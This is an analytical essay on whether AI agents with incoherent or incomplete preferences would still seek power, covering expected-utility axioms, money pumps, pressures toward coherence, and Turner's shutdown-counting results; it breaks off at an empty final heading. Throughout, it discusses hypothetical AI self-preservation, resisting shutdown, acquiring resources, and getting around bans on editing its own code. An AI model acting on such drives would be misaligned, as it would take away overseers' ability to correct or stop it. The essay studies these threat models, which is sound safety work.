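# Instrumental incentives in agents with incoherent or incomplete preferences

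## Preferences, coherence and the prediction that AI will seek power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a very wide range of final goals. In AI safety, this claim supports the prediction that capable AI agents will protect themselves and gather power, more or less whatever their goals, unless their designers prevent it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives an early version of the argument, using the example of a chess-playing robot. The paper argues that, without special precautions, the robot will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. It will adopt these aims, which nobody gave it, because they help it play chess.

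Arguments that AI will seek power are usually about an agent that can rank any two outcomes, never contradicts its own rankings, and picks whatever scores best on average. People are not much like that, and it is far from obvious that AI systems are or will be. The question is therefore whether an agent needs consistent preferences to want to survive and gain power. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, defines exactly what "consistent" means here.

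### Preferences, lotteries and utility

In the working definition used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent prefers A to B if, roughly, it considers A more desirable or more worth choosing. Some economists instead treat a preference as only a disposition to choose. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability, such as a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

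Lotteries are what give the numbers their meaning. Suppose someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. If this person is exactly indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and the lottery just described, then Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4, because the lottery's expected utility is

(3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4.

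The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary (a scale from 1 to 5 would put Bangkok at 4), so only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit this scheme. They imposed four conditions, or axioms.

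- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone offered an apple or an orange must prefer the apple, prefer the orange, or find them precisely as good as each other.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z. Someone who puts Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam must put Cardiff above Amsterdam.
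- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so terrible that a small enough chance of it is never worth running.
- *Independence*: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, then mixing each of them with the same chance of some third outcome leaves that ranking in place.

People have doubts about the last two axioms, continuity and independence. Many people say they would never risk their life to win $10, yet they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The economist Maurice Allais posed a famous puzzle for independence. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed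 from each, so independence forbids the switch.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if its ranking of lotteries always matches their expected utility under some utility function. An agent whose choices fit that description is called coherent. It can have any goals, and it need not contain a utility function or calculate anything, as long as it chooses as if it did. An agent that violates even one axiom is not coherent in this sense.

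### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent can choose between two options without having complete preferences. If it reliably takes one, it prefers that one. But if it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, it may be indifferent, or its preferences may not rank the two options at all. Slightly improving one of the options can reveal which is true.

An agent is indifferent between two options when it prefers neither, but would prefer either one if it were improved even slightly. For example, an agent that prefers more money to less is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If someone adds a dollar to one pot, the agent will prefer the pot with $11.

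An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may again prefer neither. It prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but it may still not prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it were indifferent between the egg and the album, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg. An agent without that preference therefore has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists after a small improvement to either option, and so its preferences violate completeness.

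The test predates the debate about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces it to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Ruth Chang later named it the Small Improvement Argument. In Joseph Raz's example, someone is choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career would still not seem better than the musical one.

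Some philosophers resist this conclusion. They argue that one career may really be better even though the person cannot tell which, or that "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that there is no fact about whether one career is better than the other. These objections concern value and have less force when the aim is to predict what an agent will do. If an agent is still willing to take either the egg or the album after the dollar is added, its behaviour has a gap, whatever the explanation. It is also not clear that a gap is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers think rationality constrains the judgments an agent makes without requiring it to have a judgment about everything.

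### A money pump

Breaking transitivity looks worse for an agent. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the axioms, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. This person prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same, and the sweeter cup when they taste different. If A, B and C are cups with one, two and three lumps, the coffee drinker has cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

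Suppose an agent with preferences of this shape starts out with A and 10 units of money, and cares enough about each comparison to pay 1 unit for the better option. A trader offers C in exchange for A and 1 unit. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts, and now has C and 9 units. The trader then offers B for C at the same price, which leaves the agent with B and 8 units. Finally the trader offers A for B. The agent accepts once more and ends with A and 7 units. It has exactly what it began with, minus 3 units, and it was glad to make every one of the trades. Gustafsson tells the story with a new professor who slips the dean $20 at a time to switch between three job contracts, and who ends up $60 poorer with the original contract in hand. (The dean is ready to go round again.)

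A money pump is a series of trades like this one, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. The agent in the example followed a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. It could have refused every offer and kept A and all its money.

This simple pump, however, works only on an agent that considers each offer in isolation. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance. It can see that once it holds B it will pay to get A back, so trading C for B would leave it with A and 3 units less. It would rather keep C, so it makes the first trade and refuses the second, having paid 1 unit for something it prefers to A. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the simple pump and constructs others intended to exploit agents that plan ahead.

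Whether any money pump works against preferential gaps is a separate and much-disputed question. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and the argument for independence assumes both. The argument for continuity assumes all three and is, by Gustafsson's own account, only almost a money-pump argument. Without completeness, none of these arguments can establish that preferences must be coherent.

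### From coherence to power

The best-known statement of the prediction that AI will seek power is in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012). According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, achieving certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one, because an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. Another is what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent that acquires new final goals will stop working for its present ones, so it has a reason now to prevent the change. Better reasoning and technology also make success more likely, and resources such as matter and energy are useful for almost any project. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*,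 Tarsney (2025) suggests that many if not all of these are forms of power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Self-preservation fits this description because an agent must exist to have any power.

Bostrom's thesis does not assume a utility function, only that an agent has a goal and enough intelligence to see what would help achieve it. His more extreme prediction does rely on expected utility. He imagines an agent whose only goal is the limited one of making 32 paperclips. The agent can never be entirely certain that it has made 32 good ones, and each further inspection slightly raises the probability that it has. If it maximises expected utility and has nothing better to do, it therefore keeps inspecting and acquiring resources to inspect with. This argument requires an agent that values any increase in the probability of success, however small.

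Why expect AI systems to be agents of that kind? The standard argument has three steps:

1. Capable agents avoid dominated strategies, since an agent that keeps throwing away things it values is to that extent not very capable.
2. An agent that avoids dominated strategies is coherent, because (the argument goes) any violation of the axioms exposes it to losses like those of the coffee drinker.
3. A coherent agent will, for most goals it might have, seek power and resist shutdown, because both raise the expected utility it can achieve.

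Much of this argument comes from Omohundro, who claimed that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* defends the link between good decisions and coherence. Many people add a step between coherence and power-seeking. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes the old line of thought as running from coherence to goal-directedness, by which Grace means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

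An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability is open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Bostrom argues that this gives the agent no strong general reason to make all its beliefs coherent, because doing so takes effort, and an agent that expects to meet no cunning bookmakers, or simply refuses to bet, stands to lose little. Bostrom is writing about beliefs, but the same reasoning seems to apply to preferences that expose an agent to money pumps. If it does, the first step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent can be open to a loss without ever meeting anyone who would inflict it.

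Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the last step on different grounds. The paper points out that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims, that certain things would help agents achieve their goals and that agents will in fact pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people. An argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. This objection does not depend on incoherence, since a person who declines to rob the bank may be perfectly coherent, with a single utility function that gives weight to both fairness and money. Thorstad also mentions, but sets aside, a worry that does bear on coherence. Many arguments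 that agents will pursue what would help them assume that AI agents are well described as having goals and optimising for them, often as expected-utility maximisers.

Tarsney makes that assumption openly, calls it substantive, and is sceptical of the argument that optimisation will eliminate every other kind of agent. One can therefore think that power is useful to nearly all coherent agents while doubting that AI agents will be coherent. People often conflate two questions. The first is whether capable agents will be coherent. If competition, training or self-improvement pushes them towards coherence, any gaps and cycles in their preferences are temporary, and the remaining dispute is whether coherent agents will seek power. The second is whether the prediction that AI will seek power requires coherence at all. An agent with incomplete or cyclic preferences may still have plans that it cannot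 carry out if someone switches it off.

### Gaps, cycles and shifting drives

The term "incoherent" covers agents that have little in common. One such agent might have three drives that, acting alone, would produce different rankings of three options. The first would produce A then B then C, the second B then C then A, and the third C then A then B.

Suppose an agent has three drives and chooses whatever at least two of them favour. If two drives rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, the agent has cyclic preferences even though no single drive does. This is the paradox of majority voting, which Gustafsson lists among the sources of cycles.

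Suppose the agent instead prefers one option to another only when all three drives favour it. No option in any pair meets that condition, so the agent has a preferential gap between every two options. It would still prefer A to a slightly spoiled version of A that is worse according to every drive. But it would have no preference between the spoiled A and B, as in the case of the egg and the album.

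Circumstances may instead determine which drive is in control, so that the agent acts on different rankings in different settings. It may be coherent within each setting but undo in one what it did in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who compares one pair of cars on speed, a second on safety and a third on looks, because those features happen to stand out. The three verdicts may be inconsistent. The philosopher John Broome would reply that if the setting really changes how the buyer sees a car, it belongs in the description of the option, and including it removes the inconsistency. On that view, some agents with shifting drives are coherent over a longer and more finely divided list of options.

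Some of these departures are easier to repair than others. An agent can often fill a preferential gap by adding a preference without changing its existing ones, and most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask only that incomplete preferences can be completed in this way. Removing a cycle requires giving up at least one of its preferences. Shifting drives might call for adding preferences, giving some up, or neither, depending on whether the settings ever overlap.

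It also matters a great deal which of an agent's preferences are incoherent or incomplete. An agent could have cyclic preferences about coffee, or no settled preference between eggs and albums, and still have a definite preference about whether it is running tomorrow.

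## The case that capable agents will become coherent

An agent with cyclic preferences might not keep them for long. If it is capable enough, it may find and remove the inconsistencies that leave it worse off. Its makers might remove them instead, or rivals without those weaknesses might displace it.

### Machines that repair themselves

Omohundro (2007) made an early case for this view in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. He ran a company that was trying to build self-improving software, and he expected all such systems to converge on the design of the economist's rational agent, whether they started out as neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

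Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with axioms that a rational agent ought to accept. But an AI that came about in some complicated way might not accept any particular list of axioms. It is more convincing, as Omohundro (2007) explained in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, to begin with what breaking them would cost. Anything an agent does uses some space, time, matter or free energy (energy in a form that can do work). A vulnerability is whatever makes the agent burn through these with no benefit by its own standards. A driver with cyclic preferences about Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley may go round and round the bay, using up time and petrol, without anyone having tricked them into it. (As with the coffee drinker, a driver who thinks ahead might stop somewhere.)

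Natural selection removes a weakness only in situations that animals actually meet. A male bird once took its reflection in the shiny bumper of Omohundro's car for a rival and flew at it for hours, coming back every day for a month. If birds like this one had evolved among shiny bumpers, the males that ignored them would have left more offspring and the habit would have died out. Economic competition has much the same limit, according to Omohundro (2009) in *AGI-08 Talk*, because it punishes only the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now. A self-improving machine could examine its own design, work out what might go wrong in situations it has not yet met, and fix it in advance.

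Such a machine would have a strong reason to improve its own software, because each change affects everything it does afterwards. A gain in efficiency would help for as long as the machine runs, but a mistake that altered its goals would do harm for just as long, so it should study itself closely before changing anything. It should also make its goals explicit, because its designers may have buried them in a complicated algorithm, where later changes could easily damage them. Most agents also have goals that conflict. A robot that plays both chess and checkers has to decide which to play now and how much of one it would give up for the other, and a utility function specifies that tradeoff.

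Omohundro qualified this argument by saying that the machine has an incentive to remove every irrationality "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Omohundro (2007) argued in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* that decisions about one's own program are economic decisions like any others. An agent could think about what to do, then think about how to think about it, and so on without end, but at some point acting is worth more than further thought. By the same reasoning, an agent should stop repairing its preferences when the next repair would use more resources than it saves. A sensible agent would then approach perfect coherence but probably never reach it.

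### Hospital budgets, fruit and a switch

Yudkowsky's Arbital essay reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent modifies itself. Its example is a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant for one child costs $1 million. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives. If Robert pays for the transplant when he could have bought ten more dialysis machines, he gives up 30 lives to save one. To avoid such mistakes, he must spend as if he put a single price on a life, say $500,000, taking options that cost less than that per life saved and refusing those that cost more. (Options too big for his remaining budget complicate this a little.) He can do this without ever thinking of a number, even if he finds the idea of pricing a life offensive.

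Robert has only one aim, but the argument also works for someone who wants several things. Alice, who likes both apples and oranges, starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades all eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained no oranges, which leaves her worse off however much she likes oranges. This happened because she gave up four apples for each orange and then traded two oranges away for fewer apples than that. Yudkowsky argues that if no set of relative values could explain someone's trades, then some other set of trades would have left them with more of one fruit and no less of any other.

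Choosing between gambles requires probabilities as well as values. Suppose someone with preferences like those in Allais's puzzle would choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but would choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. Yudkowsky imagines offering this person a switch, currently set to A, that selects between $1 million (A) and a 90% chance of $5 million (B). The person gets what the switch selects if a coin lands tails, and nothing if it lands heads. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. Now A means a certain $1 million, so the person pays another penny to move the switch back, and is two pennies worse off than if they had left it alone.

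Yudkowsky describes many such results as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". Each one links a kind of waste to a part of expected utility theory, and he thinks no competing theory has comparable support. He says his own examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and people dispute what the actual theorems prove.

He also admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he thinks this will make little difference to people trying to predict a powerful AI. If the AI still acts in circular ways somewhere, because the calculation needed to avoid it is too hard even for the AI, humans probably won't notice either, and the AI will look coherent to them. This claim is weaker than the claim that capable agents are coherent, and I think it is easier to believe.

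### Grace's force towards coherence

None of this settles how strong the push towards coherence is or whether it would lead to danger, and Grace took up both questions. A theorem can describe an incentive but cannot itself change an agent. Grace sees three ways the incentive could take effect: the agent may reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may reform it, or coherent agents may outcompete it.

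Grace's example is Assistant-Bot, which offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to raise the price to $7 a week to add morning classes, and accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that is no better than the $5 one, since the evening restriction makes the morning classes useless. Assistant-Bot prefers better memberships to worse ones and more money to less, but it weighs the two differently from one offer to the next. It would rather not give away a dollar a week for nothing, so it has a reason to change how it chooses.

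Grace thinks an agent that becomes coherent will more often end up as a less conflicted version of what it was than acquire a bizarre new goal, though either is possible in principle. Suppose an agent has no settled exchange rate between red and blue balls, and accepts anything from ten to fifteen blue balls per red ball. Once coherent, it will probably have a fixed rate, such as twelve, and is much less likely to have lost interest in balls and want to ride a dolphin instead.

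The remaining step in the argument is that coherence makes an agent more goal-directed. Two people who take turns driving but want to go to different towns will get less far in any direction than either would alone. An agent that resolves conflicts like this between its preferences wastes less effort, and so does more to bring about what it prefers. Grace concludes that a force for coherence is probably also a force for goal-directedness, and at least weakly a force towards danger, but offers the steps as plausible hypotheses that need more work.

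Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had already pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, even twitching on the ground. Grace replies that an agent can look coherent from outside and still be in conflict inside. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to stay and the other unable to agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are behaving the same way, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually. Similarly, an agent whose inner conflicts give it a reason to change may behave differently later, even if some utility function fits everything it has done so far.

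AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, gives four conditions for an agent to act on that reason. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it lies in a relationship among many preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must respond to the loss by wanting to change, rather than accepting it because it liked every exchange that led to it. And it must be able to alter its own preferences. The resulting pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Humans still fall for Allais's puzzle after hundreds of thousands of years, although Grace notes that computers have quickly done other things that took humans that long.

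### Does the agent care about anything?

Replying in the comments on Grace's essay, Shah narrowed the disagreement by accepting that an agent which already cares about fairly simple things does best by pursuing them coherently. He objected to arguments that start from intelligence alone and conclude that an agent must care about something. A very capable expert system (a program that answers questions in a specialised field) might not care about anything. In 2021 he thought it questionable at best whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

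Grace responded by distinguishing agents that weakly have goals, with some drive towards something at least sometimes, from agents that strongly have goals and pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence arguments help explain how an agent might move from weak goals to strong ones, but not where the weak goals come from. Shah agreed, and neither claimed to know how strong the pressure towards strong goals is.

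Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had a more basic complaint about the claim that an agent with weak goals has reason to become an expected-utility maximiser. He thought nobody knew what it meant for a real agent, though he did not call it false. Many video game characters have health points and die when these reach zero, and one could prove theorems about why more points are better. People also die if they take enough damage, but it does not follow that they have health points. Ngo thinks utility may be about as loosely related to real goals.

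Daniel Kokotajlo answered that proving good doctors must treat patients as if they had health points would be a great advance, even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that a health-point system might help doctors decide whom to treat first. But he would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points, because the designer would learn nothing about cells or tissues from the concept.

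Ngo's complaint seriously weakens the idea that Assistant-Bot will reform itself, because that idea depends on Assistant-Bot having preferences distinct from its behaviour. The complaint is less damaging to the idea that someone else will reform Assistant-Bot. The owner is losing a dollar a week and can object to that without any theory of what goes on inside the machine.

### When is a repair worth making?

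Suppose an inconsistency loses an agent 1 unit a year, and removing it would cost 50 units once. An agent that expects to run for 20 years would be spending 50 to save 20, so it should leave the inconsistency alone. It would need to run for 50 years just to break even, and then only if it valued a unit in the distant future as highly as one today. If it discounts future losses by 5% a year, even an endless series of them has a present value of only

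1 / 0.05 = 20 units.

The repair would still be a waste. At a discount rate of 2%, the losses come to 50 units and the agent breaks even. Only a very patient agent with a very long future would gain from the repair.

The work of making the change might be the smallest part of the fifty units an agent loses by revising some of its preferences. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out in *AI prediction case study 5* that an agent which becomes an expected-utility maximiser will sacrifice anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that does not understand itself well could therefore permanently lose something it cares about. A 1% chance of losing something worth 4,000 units adds 40 units to the expected loss.

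Removing cycles creates a further problem. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that ranks A first, B second and C last. The successor will never trade in a cycle, but it will pay to exchange C for A. The original agent prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor is paying to make things worse. Reversing a different preference instead would create the same problem for a different pair.

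Limited computing power may also make coherence harder to achieve. Options that differ in just 30 yes-or-no features number more than a billion, so an agent cannot compare them all. It could score them with a simple formula, which would make its ranking consistent, but the formula might leave out much of what it cares about. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem in connection with people, who face many decisions that are too complex to solve optimally and rely on rules of thumb. They favour models of resource rationality, in which a good decision-maker makes the best use of limited time and computing power. An AI has limits too, even if they are much less severe, and it may have to accept some inconsistency to decide quickly.

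An agent can also stop a loss while keeping the cyclic preferences that cause it. For example, it might adopt a rule against paying for anything it gave up within the past day. If adopting the rule costs 2 units and prevents the whole loss of 1 unit a year, the agent recovers the cost in two years.

### Rivals, markets, training and self-improvement

These sums can depend heavily on who finds the inconsistency and who pays to fix it. If a rival finds it and can extract 1 unit a day, a 50-unit repair breaks even after 50 days. The rival can do this only if it knows enough about the agent's preferences, has something to trade, and gains more from the scheme than it spends running it, and if the agent fails to notice and walk away. Humans are incoherent, but as Armstrong and colleagues observe, they are fairly good at avoiding such exploitation. They buy extended warranties and fall for marketing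 gimmicks, but they seldom lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. An expected-utility maximiser would want to stop even small losses if the fix took few enough resources, but an agent that is not yet one might put up with them.

Most swindlers lie, make threats, or use information their victim lacks, rather than exploiting cyclic preferences. These methods work even on perfectly coherent agents, so an agent with 50 units to spend on protecting itself might do better to learn to recognise lies. But AI systems have one weakness that people lack, because a rival with a copy of the system could try millions of offers on it in private and use only the ones that work.

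Market competition can push agents toward coherence even without a swindler, because wasteful agents lose business to less wasteful ones. But the waste has to be large compared with the other differences between them. If an agent earns 1,000 units a year, losing 1 of them puts it at a 0.1% disadvantage, which a slightly better product would easily outweigh. Company boards often decide by majority vote, even in very competitive industries and even though voting can produce cyclic preferences, presumably because the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages. Armstrong and colleagues raise the possibility that agents might even agree to remain less than fully rational for the sake of group cohesion.

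Selection in training can remove inconsistencies that the agent never notices. Developers adjust a model so that it earns more reward, the score they use to tell better behaviour from worse, so an inconsistency that lowers the score will tend to disappear. One repair can also benefit many copies of the model. If an inconsistency loses each of 1,000 copies 1 unit a year, a repair that uses 50 units will recover them in about 18 days. Selection in training seems to me the strongest of the four pressures on the systems that companies build now.

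However, training shares a limit with natural selection, because it can remove only the inconsistencies that lower the score in situations the training includes. Developers also need not reward outcomes alone. An owner might reward a security robot for visiting three buildings in rotation all night. The robot would travel in circles much as the driver around the bay did, and training would strengthen the habit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the usual kind of reward function, which scores each moment separately, cannot express preferences about how events unfold over time, and they recommend richer kinds that can. Developers can also penalise a coding system for how it got a program to work, even if the program is perfect. Such training may produce very reliable behaviour without producing an agent that ranks final outcomes consistently.

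Developers also don't have to aim for an agent that is coherent about everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, and that people could design tool-like systems whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit any single utility function. A translation program, for example, might rank translations consistently and have no preferences about anything else.

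Deliberate self-improvement requires the most of the agent, which has to meet all four conditions that AI Impacts lists. Designers might try to prevent it by denying the agent access to its own code. Omohundro doubts that this would stop a capable system for long, since it could build another agent to do the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software on top of its existing code and modify that layer. Self-improvement is the only one of the four pressures that can readily fix weaknesses that nobody has exploited and no training task has exposed.

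The best reason to expect this pressure to grow is that repairs may get easier. If an AI comes to understand itself well enough that a repair takes 5 units instead of 50, the agent with 20 years ahead of it should make the repair, because it would use 5 units to save 20. On the other hand, a more capable agent may draw finer distinctions among more options, which gives it more preferences to keep consistent. Finding out whether models become more consistent as they become more capable requires measurement.

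All four pressures depend on losses. If a preferential gap never causes an agent a loss, nobody has a reason to fill it, and people disagree about whether gaps must cause losses. An agent that acts on circular preferences about coffee wastes a little money, but acting on circular preferences about electricity or computing time wastes what it needs for everything else. Grace suggests that competition probably pushes agents to value the resources they need for survival coherently, even if they have nothing much like preferences. An agent could therefore become consistent about the resources that make it powerful while remaining inconsistent about most other things.

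## The case that coherence alone predicts no goals and no power-seeking

Even if these pressures made every capable AI agent coherent, the standard argument would still depend on a further step, that coherent agents seek power and resist shutdown. In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that this step fails because coherence by itself is compatible with any behaviour. For example, an agent that only twitches can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

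### A robot that only twitches

A hypothetical robot has a random number generator wired to its motors. Each second it twitches left or right, and after three seconds its battery dies. Eight sequences are possible, and this time the robot twitches left, right, right. We can define a utility function that gives 1 to the history containing that sequence and 0 to the other seven. Nothing the robot could have done would have scored higher, so it maximised this function.

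The preferences that go with the function satisfy every axiom. Of any two lotteries over the eight histories, the better one is whichever is more likely to produce left, right, right, and if the chances are equal the two are exactly as good as each other. If the robot had broken down after its first twitch, another function would have given 1 to that breakdown at that moment. (Grace's point about inner conflict does not help here, because this robot has no preferences apart from its behaviour.)

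The same construction works for agents that react to their surroundings. Shah's version gives an agent 1 point at each step for taking the action it would actually take after the history so far, and 0 for any other action. The points depend on the action and not on its result, so chance events make no difference. The scoring needs one change if an agent can destroy itself. An agent that twitches twice and then destroys itself earns 3 points, but it could earn 12 by skipping the self-destruction and then behaving as prescribed for ten more steps. If the agent can earn no more points after its first deviation from the prescribed behavior, destroying itself is optimal again.

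A robot that wants to twitch as much as possible, by contrast, would have a reason to avoid breaking down, and might stockpile batteries and fight off anyone who came to unplug it. It has a reason to seek power that the other robot lacks, even though both maximise a utility function.

Shah also considered an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". It might be intelligent in the sense of having an accurate model of the world, even though the model never affected its choices. Shah agreed that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about people and doesn't follow from the axioms.

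Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can be seen as a method of compression, which helps explain why its axioms exclude so little. Describing an agent's choices among 100 outcomes could take 4,950 comparisons, one for each pair, but if the choices are transitive, a ranked list of 100 is enough. The theorem shows that if an agent satisfies the axioms, one number per outcome also describes its choices among the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. It doesn't limit which outcomes get high numbers. Shah imagines an AI in a world without chance, where it can predict everything perfectly. The AI would never face a lottery, so its coherence would amount to little more than a consistent ranking. If a powerful AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous in that one too, and transitivity seems unlikely to be the reason.

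### Snapshots and histories

Yudkowsky's Arbital essay gives examples that seem to exclude a lot of behaviour. In one, Alice makes a series of trades and ends up with fewer apples and no more oranges. This is a mistake only because the essay says that she likes fruit and mentions nothing else she wants from the trades. If she had wanted to pass through exactly that series of fruit bowls, she would have done very well.

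In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo tried to find a definition of coherence for behaviour over time. The axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment among mutually exclusive outcomes. To apply them to a series of actions, someone has to decide what counts as an outcome. It could be the state of the world at one instant or the whole history of the universe.

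Ngo's traveller, like Omohundro's driver, goes around the bay in a circle, paying $50 each to get from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley, and from Berkeley back to San Francisco. The traveller looks incoherent if outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, because they have spent $150 to end up where they started. But if outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may value round trips, as most tourists do. No theorem requires an agent to care about momentary states rather than histories.

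Restricting preferences to snapshots would also exclude some reasonable goals. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. You couldn't tell from any snapshot whether you had succeeded, because people might have lost or forged the records of earlier readers. Similarly, someone who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest.

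Even snapshots don't really convict the traveller, who comes home slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and with new memories. Each choice on the trip was between snapshots that had never been on offer before, so the choices cannot contradict one another. We call the two San Franciscos the same because the differences seem trivial to us, but an agent could be coherent and find them hugely important. (Broome's way of rescuing the car buyer, by putting the setting into the description of each option, would rescue the traveller too.)

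Ngo concluded that people should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, a concept that is at least openly subjective. He later lost confidence in his two definitions, but not in the overall argument. Philosophers have the same problem. Bermúdez argues in *Decision Theory and Rationality* that no answers to three questions, including how finely to divide outcomes, let decision theory do everything people want it to do.

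### When most coherent agents would stay switched on

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner worked out how much depends on this choice of outcomes. For example, an agent might be able to shut down, which leads to a final state called Off, or keep running and then choose between two other final states, X and Y. If it has no ties in its preferences, it can rank the three states in six ways, and each state comes first in two of them. An agent that puts X or Y first will keep running, so four of the six rankings favour staying on. None of these agents needs to value survival for its own sake. Most rankings favour running because it gives the agent access to two of the three final states.

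Turner's general method is to take any coherent preference ordering, swap the labels on its outcomes in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting orderings favour keeping more outcomes available. Coherent orderings correspond to utility functions, so the count is the same for both. In the settings Turner's theorems cover, most orderings favour power in this sense. If a running agent could reach 16 final states instead of two, 16 out of 17 strict rankings would favour staying on.

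Now suppose the running agent chooses between X and Y at each of ten steps and cares about the whole sequence of states it observes. Staying on makes 2^10 = 1,024 sequences available, while shutting down leaves only one, Off ten times in a row. The share of rankings that favour staying on rises to 1,024 in 1,025.

The result changes if the agent cares about its actions as well as what it observes. In Turner's model, an agent that has shut down still takes an action at every step, although its actions no longer affect anything. Two histories that differ only in those actions now count as different outcomes, so there are 1,024 histories with shutdown and 1,024 without, and exactly half of the rankings favour shutting down. Power was attractive because it made more outcomes available, but here it makes no more available than shutdown does. The best behaviour for a typical ranking of this kind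 looks like random twitching. Shah's utility functions are also of this kind, because they give points for actions.

This last count assumes that the agent can keep acting after shutdown. If shutdown ended its actions, only one history could follow shutdown, and nearly every ranking would again favour staying on. The model is more natural for an agent that loses its influence but can still act.

Chess programs show the same effect of counting. In one experiment, a program scored positions at random, so its scores carried no information about which positions were good. It still played better when it searched further ahead. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest score, so the program tended to choose moves that left its pieces free to move, which is good strategy in chess. A program that looked only one move ahead would not have had this tendency.

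Turner's fractions are not probabilities that a real AI will seek power, because training doesn't pick preferences by shuffling labels. Thorstad argues that theorems like these fall short of showing that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. In 2023 Turner went further and called the extension to histories correct but practically irrelevant to aligning AI, since real systems do not behave optimally and reward functions are not their goals. (Turner's later results drop the assumption of optimal behaviour.)

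### Goals as the best explanation

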